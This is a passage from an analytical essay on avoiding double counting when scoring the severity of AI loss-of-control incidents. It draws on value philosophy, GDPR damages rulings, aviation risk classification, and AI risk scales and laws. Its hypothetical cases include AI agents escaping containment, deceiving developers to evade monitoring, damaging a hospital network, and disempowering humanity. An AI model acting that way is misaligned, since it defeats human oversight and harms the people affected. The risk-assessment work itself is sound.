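Another check in the manual is preference independence, which simple weighted sums require. It means that people can score an option on one criterion without knowing its scores on the others. The manual's example of a failure is trifle, the dessert, which a person may enjoy for the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge rather than the amount of each. To spot such failures, the Government Analysis Function suggests listening for the words "it depends". If someone can't score A's loss of control before hearing what the agent might damage, the score probably includes some of that damage.

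Checking for preference independence seems a less reliable way to reveal double counting than the manual suggests. The check is supposed to work because a person scoring the same value a second time will want to look at the first score. But in one of the manual's own examples, transport projects list both the number of accidents avoided and the money saved by avoiding them. Someone could easily score the number of accidents without looking at the money, and the check would miss the duplicate. The check can also indicate double counting where there is none. Under the argument from self-government, I depends on how many people's lives the agent affects, so a rater has a good reason to ask what the agent can reach.

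### Leaving the intrinsic harm out

Deleting the intrinsic column to avoid double counting undercounts the harm if loss of control matters in itself. A failure under full control that scores 25 points would then rank above entry A, which would score 20, even though it should rank below it.

People do leave out things they care about. In one study, Bond and colleagues asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school again and to write down every objective that mattered. The students then ticked the relevant objectives on a prepared list of 28. The 62 who completed the task correctly ticked 13.6 on average, but had written down only 6.0 of these themselves. Important objectives were among those missing, as 71% of the students had left out at least one of their own top five and 10% had left out the most important one.

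Marttunen and colleagues describe the reverse problem in public decisions, where lists of objectives tend to grow too long because each group adds its own concerns. They explain the difference from the earlier findings by noting that the MBA students worked alone, while a facilitator usually guides public decisions and tries to include everyone. An engineer filling in a risk register alone is more like the students and may forget self-government, while a committee of lawyers, engineers and civil society groups is more likely to enter it several times.

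### Basic intrinsic value

Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to add up how good or bad a whole situation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives an example with three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30 points, or 60 in total. The situation also contains each pair of these goods, and the pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50. Adding the pairs to the individual goods gives 180, even though the original 60 already included every good.

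Gilbert Harman argued in 1967 that avoiding such results requires a notion of basic intrinsic value. Roughly, a thing has basic value if its value doesn't come from the value of something else, such as one of its parts. The sum should include only basic values, so it counts each of the three goods but not pairs of them, which have value only because of their members. Harman did not find a way to prove that adding basic values always gives the value of the whole. In *Basic Intrinsic Value*, Feldman (2000) defended adding basic values, at least to find the value of entire worlds.

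The rule also explains why a harmful cause gets no points of its own. If an escape is bad only because it brings down a hospital's network, and the outage is bad only because patients die, then all the badness is in the deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that the earlier links in such a chain contribute no value of their own. C is therefore a forecast of how bad the later damage will be, and the assessor enters it under the loss of control for convenience.

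A similar mistake can occur within the C score alone. In *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, Perrine (2023) imagines a man called George enjoying a beer after work. Drinking it causes him some pleasure, some pleasure in the beer and a great deal of pleasure in the beer. All three descriptions are true, but they describe the same pleasure. An assessor who lists "hospital disrupted", "patients harmed" and "patients harmed by disruption" as separate kinds of damage could likewise count the same injuries three times, even when the I score is zero.

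The main objection to adding basic values comes from Moore's view that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. W. D. Ross compared a situation in which a good person is happy and a bad person is unhappy with one in which the good person is unhappy and the bad person is happy. Both contain the same virtue, vice, happiness and unhappiness, so their sums are equal, but Ross thought the first was better.

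Someone could similarly think it worse for people to die because of a machine that nobody could stop than for the same deaths and an equal loss of control to occur separately. If the combination made entry A 5 points worse, its severity would be 10 + 20 + 5 = 35, and I + C would be too low. Whether the combination does make it worse is a substantive question. Brown (2020) argues in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that whether values add up matters only when, roughly, the parts can exist independently. They can here, because entry C has a loss of control without damage and entry B has damage without a loss of control.

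Feldman replies that a value counts as basic only if no such combination can cancel it. This keeps the addition valid, but it doesn't help an assessor decide whether the loss of control in entry A meets the requirement. Philosophers also disagree about the definition. Perrine criticises Feldman's account and two others, then proposes a new one. An assessor who thinks the extra 5 points are justified can still add them as a separate third term with a stated reason. If the assessor includes them in the intrinsic score instead, readers of the register won't be able to tell them from leakage.

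## Counting a raised risk and then the damage

An assessor who separates the two components perfectly can still count the same damage twice, by scoring an incident when it happens and again when its effects arrive. When entry A's agent escapes, nobody knows whether it will do any damage, so the assessor adds 20 points for the raised risk. A year later the agent brings down a hospital's network, and someone adds 1,000 points for that. The total still includes the 20 points, which were a forecast of this damage.

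### One hundred escapes

The error is easy to miss in a single case, because 20 points is small next to 1,000. Suppose an organisation has 100 incidents like entry A and scores each at 20 points for raised risk, for a total of 2,000. Two of the agents later do 1,000 points of damage each, which adds another 2,000. If the organisation keeps both figures, it records 4,000 points of later damage, twice what occurred.

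Replacing the expected figure with the actual one when the outcome is known prevents this double counting. For each of the 98 escapes that caused no damage, the organisation replaces 20 with 0, which takes 1,960 points off the total. For each of the other two, it replaces 20 with 1,000, which adds 1,960 back.

| Escapes | Booked at the time | After replacement | Both figures kept |
|---|---|---|---|
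| 98 with no damage | 1,960 | 0 | 1,960 |
| 2 with damage | 40 | 2,000 | 2,040 |
| All 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The total stays at 2,000 only because damage followed in exactly 2% of cases. Even if 2% is the right probability and the escapes are independent, there is a 13% chance that none of the 100 agents does damage and a 5% chance that five or more do. Keeping both figures always adds the 2,000 points of forecast to the correct total. The result is 2,000 instead of zero if no agent does damage, and 7,000 instead of 5,000 if five do.

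The intrinsic component does not need replacing, because people did lose control in all 100 cases. At 10 points each, those cases add 1,000 points, which brings the correct total to 3,000. Keeping both figures for the damage gives 5,000, so the inflation factor is 1.67, the same as for complete leakage in entry A.

Insurers already work this way. They set aside an estimated amount for each open claim and remove the estimate as they pay or close the claim.

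Some outcomes emerge only gradually. Entry A's operator never recovers the agent, so the agent could do more damage after the first incident. The consequence figure should be the damage so far plus the expected further damage. If the agent has done 1,000 points of damage and has a 1% chance of doing another 1,000, the figure is 1,000 + 10 = 1,010.

### Registers and incident logs

Entry A keeps its 20 points in the risk register even if last year's escapes did no damage, because the register covers future escapes, whose outcomes are unknown. In the incident log, which records past events, each harmless escape scores zero for consequences once the organisation is confident that it will cause no later harm.

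Copying figures between the log and the register causes mistakes in both directions. An assessor who puts the log's zeros into the register after a quiet year will be scoring escaped agents as safe, when the lack of damage may only have been luck. Leaving the register's 20s in the log will overstate the damage by 1,960 points.

The log should still inform the register. If five of the 100 escapes had led to damage, the assessor would have some reason to think that 2% was too low, and raising the estimate to 5% would raise the consequence component from 20 to 50. This isn't double counting, because the assessor is using past damage as evidence about future damage and isn't adding it to anything. For the same reason, a log can keep the original forecasts in their own column so that people can check how good they were, as long as nobody adds that column to the one for actual damage.

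### Whether a risk is itself a harm

Someone could defend the 4,000 points by arguing that the raised risk was a harm too. All 100 escapes put people in danger, and two of them also caused damage. The best-known defence of this idea is *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) by the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein. According to a student essay in *Lex Loci* (2013), she treats exposure to risk as a harm on a par with outcomes such as physical injury.

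Philosophers test the claim that a risk is itself a harm on "pure" risks, which never lead to the feared outcome and which the person at risk never discovers, so distress can't explain any harm. Rowe (2021), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, imagines a drunk driver, Beth, who narrowly misses a pedestrian, Adam, without him noticing. Rowe thinks Beth may well have wronged Adam, but that the risk did not harm him, because a mere risk cannot interfere with anyone's interests.

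Stefánsson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies with the case of a different Beth, who has a heart condition that severe stress could make fatal. She never experiences such stress or learns of the condition. Stefánsson argues that a risk like hers can be a harm if it is objective, meaning that its probability is a fact about the world and not just a measure of what somebody knows.

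The legal philosopher Stephen Perry objects to counting risk as a harm. If earlier causes fix everything that happens, someone with complete information could have named in advance the two agents that would do damage. The other 98 were then never going to hurt anyone, and the 2% described only the assessor's ignorance. *Lex Loci* gives Finkelstein's answer that this counts against risk as a harm only if outcomes are the only harms that count. Her answer is fair, but she still has to explain what the people near the 98 harmless agents lost.

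Other defenders of the view that risk is itself a harm try to explain why. Adriana Placani argues in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* (2017) that deliberately imposing a risk on people who have not consented can both wrong and harm them. Zhou argues in *Undesirably risky affairs* that a risk can harm people because they do not want to run it, but acknowledges that most writers reject the idea that exposure to risk is a harm. In a 2012 paper reviewed in Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013), John Oberdiek makes the more limited claim that imposing a risk is wrong unless something justifies it, even if no injury follows and the victim feels no distress. He reasons that danger takes away safe options. Someone who crosses a field of hidden traps without stepping on one still had fewer safe paths than they should have had.

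### Whether that justifies counting twice

Even if Finkelstein is right, the 4,000 points are wrong. The 20 points for each escape are only a forecast of damage. If exposure is a harm as well, the assessor needs a separate amount for it, with a separate reason for its size. Call this amount R. The correct total for later damage and exposure is then

2,000 + 100R

If exposure to the danger from one escaped agent is worth 3 points, the total is 2,300. The total is 4,000 only if R is 20, which would make being exposed to the danger exactly as bad as the damage one should expect from it. Neither Finkelstein's position nor any other discussed here implies that the two are equally bad.

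Setting R at 20 would also make a 2% chance of losing 1,000 points as bad as a certain loss of 40. People should then be willing to give up 39 points to avoid an expected loss of 20, which is odd. The 1,000 harm points should already reflect how bad the large loss is. Insurance is different because it covers money, and people pay more than the expected loss partly because losing a lot of money at once hurts more than losing the same amount in small pieces.

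The amount for exposure would stay in the log after the outcome was known, because the 98 harmless agents would have exposed people to danger as much as the other two. That amount would also belong in the register from the start. Otherwise the organisation would count exposure as a harm only after an escape, when it was too late to prevent the exposure.

If danger is bad because it reduces people's autonomy, as Oberdiek argues, then R may also overlap with the 10 points for the loss of control itself. An assessor who adds R for this reason should check that those points don't already cover the lost options.

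A similar dispute arises in law when someone exposed to a risk wants to sue before any injury appears. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, reports that American courts are deeply divided over such claims and argues against allowing them, since risk alone does not set back anyone's interests. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, propose letting people sue over unreasonable risks without showing harm. A legal system could compensate expected damage by paying 20 to each of 100 people at risk, or wait and pay 1,000 to each of the two who are injured. Either policy costs 2,000. A court that did both would have to deduct the 20 from the later payment or justify it as compensation for something else.

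### Loss of control over personal data

European judges have had to set compensation for a loss of control whose consequences may come later or never. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to compensation for "non-material damage", such as distress. Its preamble lists loss of control over personal data as an example of damage, alongside identity theft and financial loss. The same kind of mixed list can cause double counting in a risk register.

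The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted these provisions in *Agentsia po vpisvaniyata* (2024), case C-200/23. Bulgaria's company register had put a woman's identity number, address and signature online as part of her company's founding document, and she wanted them removed. A lower court awarded her 500 leva, about €255, for her fear of abuse and her sense of powerlessness. The CJEU ruled that even a brief loss of control can cause non-material damage, with no need for further tangible consequences. But the claimant must show that she suffered damage, however small, and if she relies on fear of future misuse, the national court must check that the fear is well founded.

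According to the CJEU's *Follow-up decisions*, the Bulgarian Supreme Administrative Court decided in April 2025 that she had not proved any damage, so she received nothing.

The German Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled differently in *VI ZR 10/24*, its November 2024 decision on Facebook scraping. In 2018 and 2019, unknown people entered random phone numbers into a Facebook feature for finding contacts, matched the numbers to profiles and copied the data. Details of about 533 million users appeared online in 2021. One of those users sued for at least €1,000. A regional court awarded him €250, but a higher court overturned the award.

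The BGH sent the case back without awarding any money itself. It held that a proven loss of control is itself the damage, and that fears can only deepen or enlarge it. Someone who can't prove a loss of control can still claim for a well-founded fear of misuse, but a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. The BGH said it would see no legal objection to about €100 for the loss of control alone. Psychological effects beyond the ordinary inconvenience could justify more.

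The BGH treated future damage separately. The user had also asked for a declaration that Facebook's operator must pay for any later financial loss and for non-material damage that was not yet foreseeable. The BGH found this admissible because his data were still online. If a fraudster later took €1,000 from him, he could claim the €1,000 then. This avoids the error in the 100 escapes, because he isn't compensated first for a 2% chance of fraud and then again for the fraud itself.

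Compensation for fear fits this arrangement. A person who spends two years worrying about fraud suffers during those years whether or not the fraud happens, so the worry and the stolen money are different losses. Judges would double count only if they based the award for fear on the money the person might lose. They use the risk to decide whether a fear is well founded, and so who can claim, but the amount depends on how badly the person was affected.

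The BGH's guidance on amounts leaves more room for double counting. One possible guide it suggests is the cost of regaining control, for instance by changing a phone number, which doesn't depend on expected fraud. But the BGH also tells judges to consider how sensitive the data are, how many people can see them and for how long. These factors affect both how much control the user has lost and the chance of misuse. A judge who raised the €100 because criminals were likely to use the data would be compensating the user in advance for some of the later damage.

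A second BGH ruling, from November 2025, shows how the items can multiply. Hackers had offered a music streaming service's user data for sale. Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026), a law firm's highly critical commentary, counts four grounds for damage in the judgment:

- A contractor kept the data after its contract ended.
- Other people then obtained the data from the contractor.
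- They misused the data by offering them for sale.
- The user feared further misuse.

The BGH also held that earlier leaks of the same data affect only the amount of compensation, because every new theft deepens the loss of control and raises the risk of misuse. Clyde & Co's objection that nobody can lose control of the same data several times seems too strong, since a person whose address ten strangers know loses more control when ten thousand get it. The reference to a raised risk of misuse is more open to objection. If that risk increases the sum for loss of control, and the company must also pay for misuse when it occurs, the user is compensated twice for part of the same loss.

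Lawyers still disagree about whether losing control of data is damage or only a cause of damage, which is the same dispute as the one over the intrinsic component. Allnutt and Becker (2025), in *GDPR damages for loss of control*, conclude that it can be damage in itself, and that claimants must prove distress as a separate harm. A German court had asked the CJEU to settle the matter, but the request was withdrawn in February 2026 (Allnutt and Becker, 2026). The next month, in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the CJEU repeated that non-material damage includes loss of control if the claimant actually suffered it.

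German courts have awarded similar small sums. The Federal Labour Court gave an employee €200 in May 2025 for data his employer had passed to its parent company, and the Munich Higher Regional Court considered €250 appropriate in *14 U 881/25 e* (2025). But Freshfields (2026), another law firm, describes a March 2026 ruling in which a higher regional court found no loss of control where there was no realistic risk of misuse. Under that approach, a harmless case like entry C would score zero.

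### Near misses in aviation

Most of the incidents that aviation authorities record hurt nobody. Under the replacement rule their consequence score is zero, but a near miss between two airliners is still a warning about later flights. The European Risk Classification Scheme, which national authorities in the EU have had to use since 2023, therefore rates an incident by the accident it could have become. The method has three steps:

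1. The assessor chooses the most likely type of accident that could have followed, such as a collision in the air, and estimates how many people it could have killed, mainly from the size of the aircraft. This gives a letter for severity, up to X for more than 100 possible deaths.
2. The assessor goes through eight kinds of barrier, from the design of the aircraft to a last-moment recovery, and notes which failed, which stopped the incident and which remained. Each barrier has a weight. The weights of those that worked or remained add up to a total, which converts to a number from 0 to 9, where 0 means that nothing was left to prevent the accident.
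3. The letter and the number pick out a cell in a matrix, whose colour indicates how urgently the authority should act.

Suppose a controller sends two large airliners to the same altitude, and neither crew notices until a cockpit alarm prompts one of them to climb. A collision could have killed more than 100 people, and few barriers remained to prevent it. The incident therefore gets a worse rating than if the controller had corrected the mistake a minute earlier, although nobody is hurt in either case.

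Each cell also has a numerical value, so that analysts can add up many incidents. The matrix includes both accidents and near misses, which makes the total useful for tracking danger but unsuitable as a measure of harm. For example, a simpler scale might score each incident by its expected deaths. If 99 near misses each had a 1% chance of killing 100 people, and one crash killed 100, the near misses would contribute 99 and the crash 100. The total would be 199, but only 100 people died.

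An organisation could rate escaped AI agents in a similar way. The barriers might include limits on the agent's permissions, a sealed network, an automatic alarm and an operator who happens to be watching. If the operator was the only barrier that prevented a disaster, the escape deserves a high rating and the failed barriers need urgent repair. The rating should go in its own column of the log, and the figure for actual damage should still be zero.

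## How published AI scales and laws score loss of control

Several published severity scales and laws already cover loss of control. Most of them score the damage that follows and give no separate points for the loss of control itself. This avoids the error that inflated entry A, because there is no intrinsic score for an assessor to raise on account of expected damage. The same damage can still be counted twice if two axes measure the same thing, or if two risks on a list belong to one causal chain.

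### One estimate for two axes

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, which Apollo Research published in November 2025, rates scenarios on separate axes for severity and persistence. To find scenarios, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments. They kept passages that explained in detail how events led to an outcome and that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, which left 40. Only 12 were concrete enough that they could estimate the economic impact. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, and the other eight include pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure.

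Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate of economic impact for both axes, severity and persistence. They argue that a disaster usually costs more if it hurts more people, and also if it is harder to stop. They cite research showing that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions do more economic damage. In a footnote they accept that severity and persistence can differ, but consider them roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios.

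The axes are logarithmic, with $1 at zero and $550 trillion at 100:

position = 100 × log(dollars) / log(550 trillion)

An event that costs $20 billion therefore scores 70 on both axes. Each of the 12 scenarios has the same score on one axis as on the other, so they all lie on a diagonal line, and a single axis would give the same information. Suppose a faulty trading system does $20 billion of damage in an hour and then stops by itself, while an escaped agent does $2 billion a year for ten years. Both score 70 for persistence, although only the agent was hard to stop.

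The graph doesn't count anything twice, because Stix and colleagues never add the two axes together. If a company copied both scores into a risk register and added them, the $20 billion event would score 140, even though both scores come from the same estimate. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original amounts, so the company would in effect be squaring the damage.

Double counting can also happen inside the dollar estimate. Doubling the damage moves an event by only 2 points out of 100, but that can still change its category. Stix and colleagues put the line between a "deviation" and a "bounded" loss of control at about $1.4 billion, which is a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 American national risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. An event that costs $800 million is a deviation, but counting its damage twice would raise the estimate to $1.6 billion and make it a bounded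 loss of control.

Stix and colleagues go further and propose that events below the line are not loss of control at all, since none of their 12 scenarios falls there. This inference seems weak, because people who write a detailed scenario tend to choose a dramatic one, and the last filter then kept only scenarios with a price. The proposal also makes the amount of damage part of the definition. Entry C, the escaped agent in a sealed network, has no obvious place in this scheme. It does no damage, but nobody ever regains control of it, and a deviation is supposed to be easy to contain.

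The top category, "strict" loss of control, covers events that are permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Although the category is named for the loss of control, it already includes the deaths, so an assessor who entered "strict loss of control" in a register and then added points for extinction would count the same deaths twice.

Stix and colleagues leave out human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain. This excludes the cases where counting loss of control as a harm in itself would matter most. Even if these cases were included, a cost estimate would handle some of them badly. For example, if an AI system took power and made everyone richer, the economic impact would be a gain, which the formula can't score.

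### Harm categories without a column for control

Other scales sort damage by kind instead of converting it all into money. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the five years to 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The rounds ran from September to November 2025. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was.

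A table defines the levels for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. Loss of control isn't one of the ten, but an expert could record it under two. The catastrophic level for human rights is their complete abolition, and for democratic norms it includes "authoritarian lock-in". Living under an AI system that people could never remove might fit either description, even if nobody was injured.

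The column for physical harm also leaves room for double counting, though less obviously. Its catastrophic level is more than a million deaths "or existential threat to humanity". A threat is a raised risk, whereas the other entries in the column are injuries and deaths. Suppose an expert believes there is a 20% chance that an AI system escapes and endangers everyone, but only a 1% chance that it kills more than a million people. The expert should put 20 points on the catastrophic level if threats count, but 1 point if only deaths do. Two experts with the same beliefs could therefore give very different answers.

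MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level if several kinds of harm were possible. This avoids counting the same damage twice within a single risk. The table uses the same dollar ranges for property damage and financial loss, so a fire that destroys a $5 million building is level 3 in both columns, although the owner has lost only $5 million. Taking the highest level gives 3, whereas adding the levels would give 6. The rule also means that a modest loss of self-government adds nothing to the score of an event that kills people.

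MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* applies a similar scale to events that have already happened. A language model reads reports from the AI Incident Database, which the public and experts contribute to, and rates each incident from negligible to catastrophic in 13 categories. Ten of the categories derive from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank. The ten columns in the expert study also draw on that framework. The other three categories are psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

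MIT points out that counts in the tracker overlap because one incident can cause several types of harm. If an agent brings down a hospital's network, injures patients and exposes their records, the incident appears in at least three categories. These are different harms, so the ratings are correct, but adding the categories together would count the incident more than once. A single harm can also fit more than one category. An abused child's trauma, for example, could count both as psychological harm and as part of the abuse.

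The tracker is poorly suited to finding harmless losses of control. Its negligible level includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so entry C would look the same as an incident that caused slight damage. It also leaves out harms that build up over many events, so it would miss people losing control gradually through thousands of small decisions to delegate.

Anthropic's list of harms comes closer to treating loss of control as a separate harm, because it includes effects on individual autonomy alongside physical, psychological, economic and societal effects. If a chatbot manipulates someone into giving away their savings, an assessor can record both the lost money and the interference with the person's choices, which are different losses. The assessor would be double counting if they rated the effect on autonomy as severe because the savings were large. The list doesn't tell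 assessors to add the five kinds of effect together, so any double counting would depend on how they used it.

### Two risks for one loss of control

The expert study avoids counting damage twice within a risk, but its 24 risks overlap. Two of them are close to loss of control:

| Risk | What it covers | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, and may deceive people, seek power or spread copies of themselves | Mostly an event that leads to damage |
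| Loss of human agency and autonomy | People handing key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control, so that people may feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape their lives or think less well | Mostly a harm to people |

Entry A fits the first description, and a society that gradually hands its decisions to obedient AI systems fits the second. An AI takeover fits both. The two ratings would work like the consequence and intrinsic components if the experts counted deaths and destruction only in the first and lost self-government only in the second. But the experts had no instruction to do this, so they could have included lost self-government in the first rating and deaths that might follow in the second.

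The second description also combines feeling disempowered, which is a psychological effect, with being unable to shape one's life, which is a loss of autonomy. An expert who rates the risk highly could have either in mind.

A larger overlap involves a third risk, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". Its definition includes mass harm caused by misaligned AI systems, so a cyberattack by a system pursuing its own goals falls under both risks. One expert who commented on AI pursuing its own goals predicted "sophisticated, sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure".

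A fourth risk, "competitive dynamics", comes earlier in the same causal chain. It covers races between developers or states that make the release of unsafe systems more likely. A race could lead a company to release a misaligned system with dangerous capabilities, and the resulting catastrophe would count under all three risks. Without further measures, the experts' average probability of catastrophe by 2030 is 16.6% for competitive dynamics, about 17% for AI pursuing its own goals and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. These add up to about 55%. But if every catastrophe from competitive dynamics or from AI pursuing its own goals also counted under dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%.

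Saeri and colleagues warn that the 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe don't imply a high chance that at least one will happen, because they didn't assess the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's web summary, reports the 18 risks without this warning. The study's supplement describes the list of risks as designed to be mutually exclusive, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the main text that dangerous capabilities and weapons overlap in practice. The footnote is more convincing because it gives the example of an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon.

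A separate problem with the study's severity ranking is that Saeri and colleagues average levels numbered from 1 to 5, although the levels form an ordinal scale. An expert who splits the points equally between levels 3 and 5 gets an average of 4, the same as one who puts them all on level 4. For physical harm, level 5 means more than a million deaths, so the first expert gives that outcome a 50% chance and the second gives it no chance. The chances of catastrophe are more useful to an assessor than the averages. For the top five risks, these chances range from 12.8% to 21.5%, while the averages are all between 3.44 and 3.49.

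It is also unclear what the experts were comparing each risk with. One asked whether the survey was about the total harm or the difference from a world without the AI system. The expert gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some patients and can keep them from getting a transplant. If the alternative were a better blood test that those patients couldn't afford, the formula might be responsible for fewer deaths than it seemed. The same ambiguity affects loss of control, because the consequence component should include only damage that loss of control makes more likely.

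The results are weak evidence that the ten kinds of harm leave something out. "Overreliance and unsafe use", which includes dependence that weakens people's autonomy, ranked eighth when all the experts chose their top concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the harm table may not fully capture some of the experts' concerns. But the two rankings came from different groups, since only experts in a given risk rated its severity, and overreliance may be easier to notice in daily life.

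### Damage at the end of a causal path

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* brings in a method from nuclear power and aerospace that is similar to STPA in separating causes from losses. Assessors trace a path from some feature of the AI system, such as a skill or its access to the internet, through intermediate steps to an "impact domain". This is the part of society, nature or a person's life that suffers the harm. Assessors give a severity level only to the final outcome, and work out its likelihood from the steps. In a simplified example from the paper,

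P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Entry A is easy to score in this way. The escape is one step on a path whose overall likelihood is one in a thousand, and the severity is that of the damage alone. The loss of control therefore affects how likely the damage is, and the damage is counted once. If it also matters that people lose their say over their own affairs, an assessor can trace a second path that ends in that loss.

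The scale has six severity levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Before rounding, the thresholds rise by factors of 21, 34, 55, 89 and 144, which are consecutive Fibonacci numbers. The levels also have thresholds for money, jobs and other harms. At four of the six levels, the money threshold is $10 million for each death, so 20 deaths correspond to $200 million.

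These numbers make the scale more useful than a plain ordinal one, because an assessor knows how large the steps are. They also make errors visible. The fourth level starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, but at $10 million per death, 40,000 deaths would equal $400 billion. This looks like a mistake, and it would put an event that costs between $40 billion and $400 billion at level 4 instead of level 3.

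Loss of control has no row in the table of severity levels, but it appears among the paper's examples. In the example for the highest level, a system with exceptional reasoning "robustly" disempowers humanity. This puts disempowerment on the same level as 500 million deaths. The example doesn't separate what people lose by being powerless from what the system might do to them afterwards. An assessor who wrote one scenario ending in disempowerment and another ending in the resulting deaths could rate both at the highest level, partly because of the same deaths.

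Such overlaps are common because the method's categories overlap by design, so that assessors miss fewer risks. The report card protects against double counting by taking the highest risk level in each group of system features, and then the highest of all. If two assessors describe the same disaster under "internet access" and "cybersecurity knowledge", the highest level stays the same. Scenarios about interactions between features also have their own column. The paper's stated reason for using the maximum is to keep the worst risks from disappearing in an average, so protection from double counting seems to be a side effect.

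This protection doesn't cover a second output of the method, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood and so counts the duplicate disaster as two. An assessor can also assign one scenario to several broad categories, such as failing infrastructure and failing public health. Adding up the expected losses for each category would then count some of the damage twice.

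### What counts as an incident in law

Laws on AI incidents mostly set out which incidents a company has to report and don't measure how severe they were. Lawmakers still have to choose whether loss of control is enough to require a report, whether it must also raise the risk of harm, or whether someone must already have been hurt.

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced models. Stix and colleagues mention that it includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. The statute attaches a condition to this. It lists four kinds of incident:

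- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

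The statute defines a "catastrophic risk" as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. One way such a risk can arise is for a model to evade the control of its developer or user. The statute therefore always treats loss of control as a cause of damage rather than a harm in itself.

Under these definitions, entry A is not a critical safety incident on the day the agent escapes. It becomes one if the agent later brings down a hospital's network and a patient is injured. If the agent deceived its developer to escape, the increased risk could be enough to make it a critical safety incident, even if nobody is injured. But an agent that escaped without deception, did $500 million of property damage and hurt nobody would fall outside all four definitions.

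The same agent could also qualify twice, first for deceiving its developer and later for injuring someone. This is harmless if the reports only serve as warnings, but from 2027 California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of the incidents. If the office counted reports without linking those about the same agent, the summary could count one incident as two.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 defined a "safety incident" as either critical harm or one of several events that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of such harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The events included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the escape of its weights, and a critical failure of the controls on it. Loss of control therefore counted only if there was evidence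 that it increased the risk of critical harm, but the harm did not have to occur. Entry A would probably have qualified on the day of the escape, if the agent was capable of causing harm on that scale.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. Where New York follows California's definition, a loss of control counts only if it injures or kills someone, involves deception that shows a raised risk, or causes harm on a catastrophic scale.

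The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines loss of control much more widely. As Stix and colleagues quote it, the definition includes any scenario in which an AI system acts against its instructions, breaks rules set by its designers or operators, or goes beyond the scope they intended. It also includes unpredictable behaviour, the only item that has to be harmful to humanity. A chatbot that answered in French after being told to use English would meet the first condition. The bill would require the Department of Energy to assess the likelihood of loss of control, which under this definition would be close to certain.

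Stix and colleagues argue that minor failures fall outside the definition of loss of control in the EU's code of practice, because the code deals with systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. If they are right, the definition also has an unstated damage condition. An assessor who scored loss of control as an event under this definition and then added points for its market impact would need to check that the first score didn't already include that impact.

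### The scales and laws compared

The severity scale that Gomez called for in 2025 still doesn't seem to exist. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* classifies incidents by whether control can be regained, not by how much harm they do. In June 2026, Apollo Research published a map of the ways using AI for AI research could lead to loss of control. The map traces causes, so an assessor would still need a separate scale for severity.

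| Scale or law | How it treats loss of control | How the same damage could enter twice | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Loss of Control Playbook* | An event, scored by its economic damage | Someone adds severity and persistence, which use one estimate | The axes stay separate |
| Saeri and colleagues | An event in one risk and a harm in another | Someone adds risks that belong to one causal chain | Highest level within each risk, and a warning about joint probability |
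| MIT's incident tracker | No category of its own | Someone adds counts across categories | A warning that counts overlap |
| *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* | A step towards damage, though one example treats disempowerment as an outcome | Someone counts or adds overlapping scenarios | The report card uses the highest level |
| Anthropic's list of harms | A possible harm to autonomy | Someone raises the autonomy rating because of other damage | No total |
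| California's Senate Bill 53 | A cause that must lead to death or injury, unless deception shows a raised risk or the harm is catastrophic | Someone counts two reports about one agent | No severity score |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | An event that must show a raised risk of critical harm | Someone counts the raised risk and the later harm as two incidents | No severity score |
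| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | An event, with or without damage | Someone adds damage to a score that already includes it | No severity score in the definition |

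## Separating the two components

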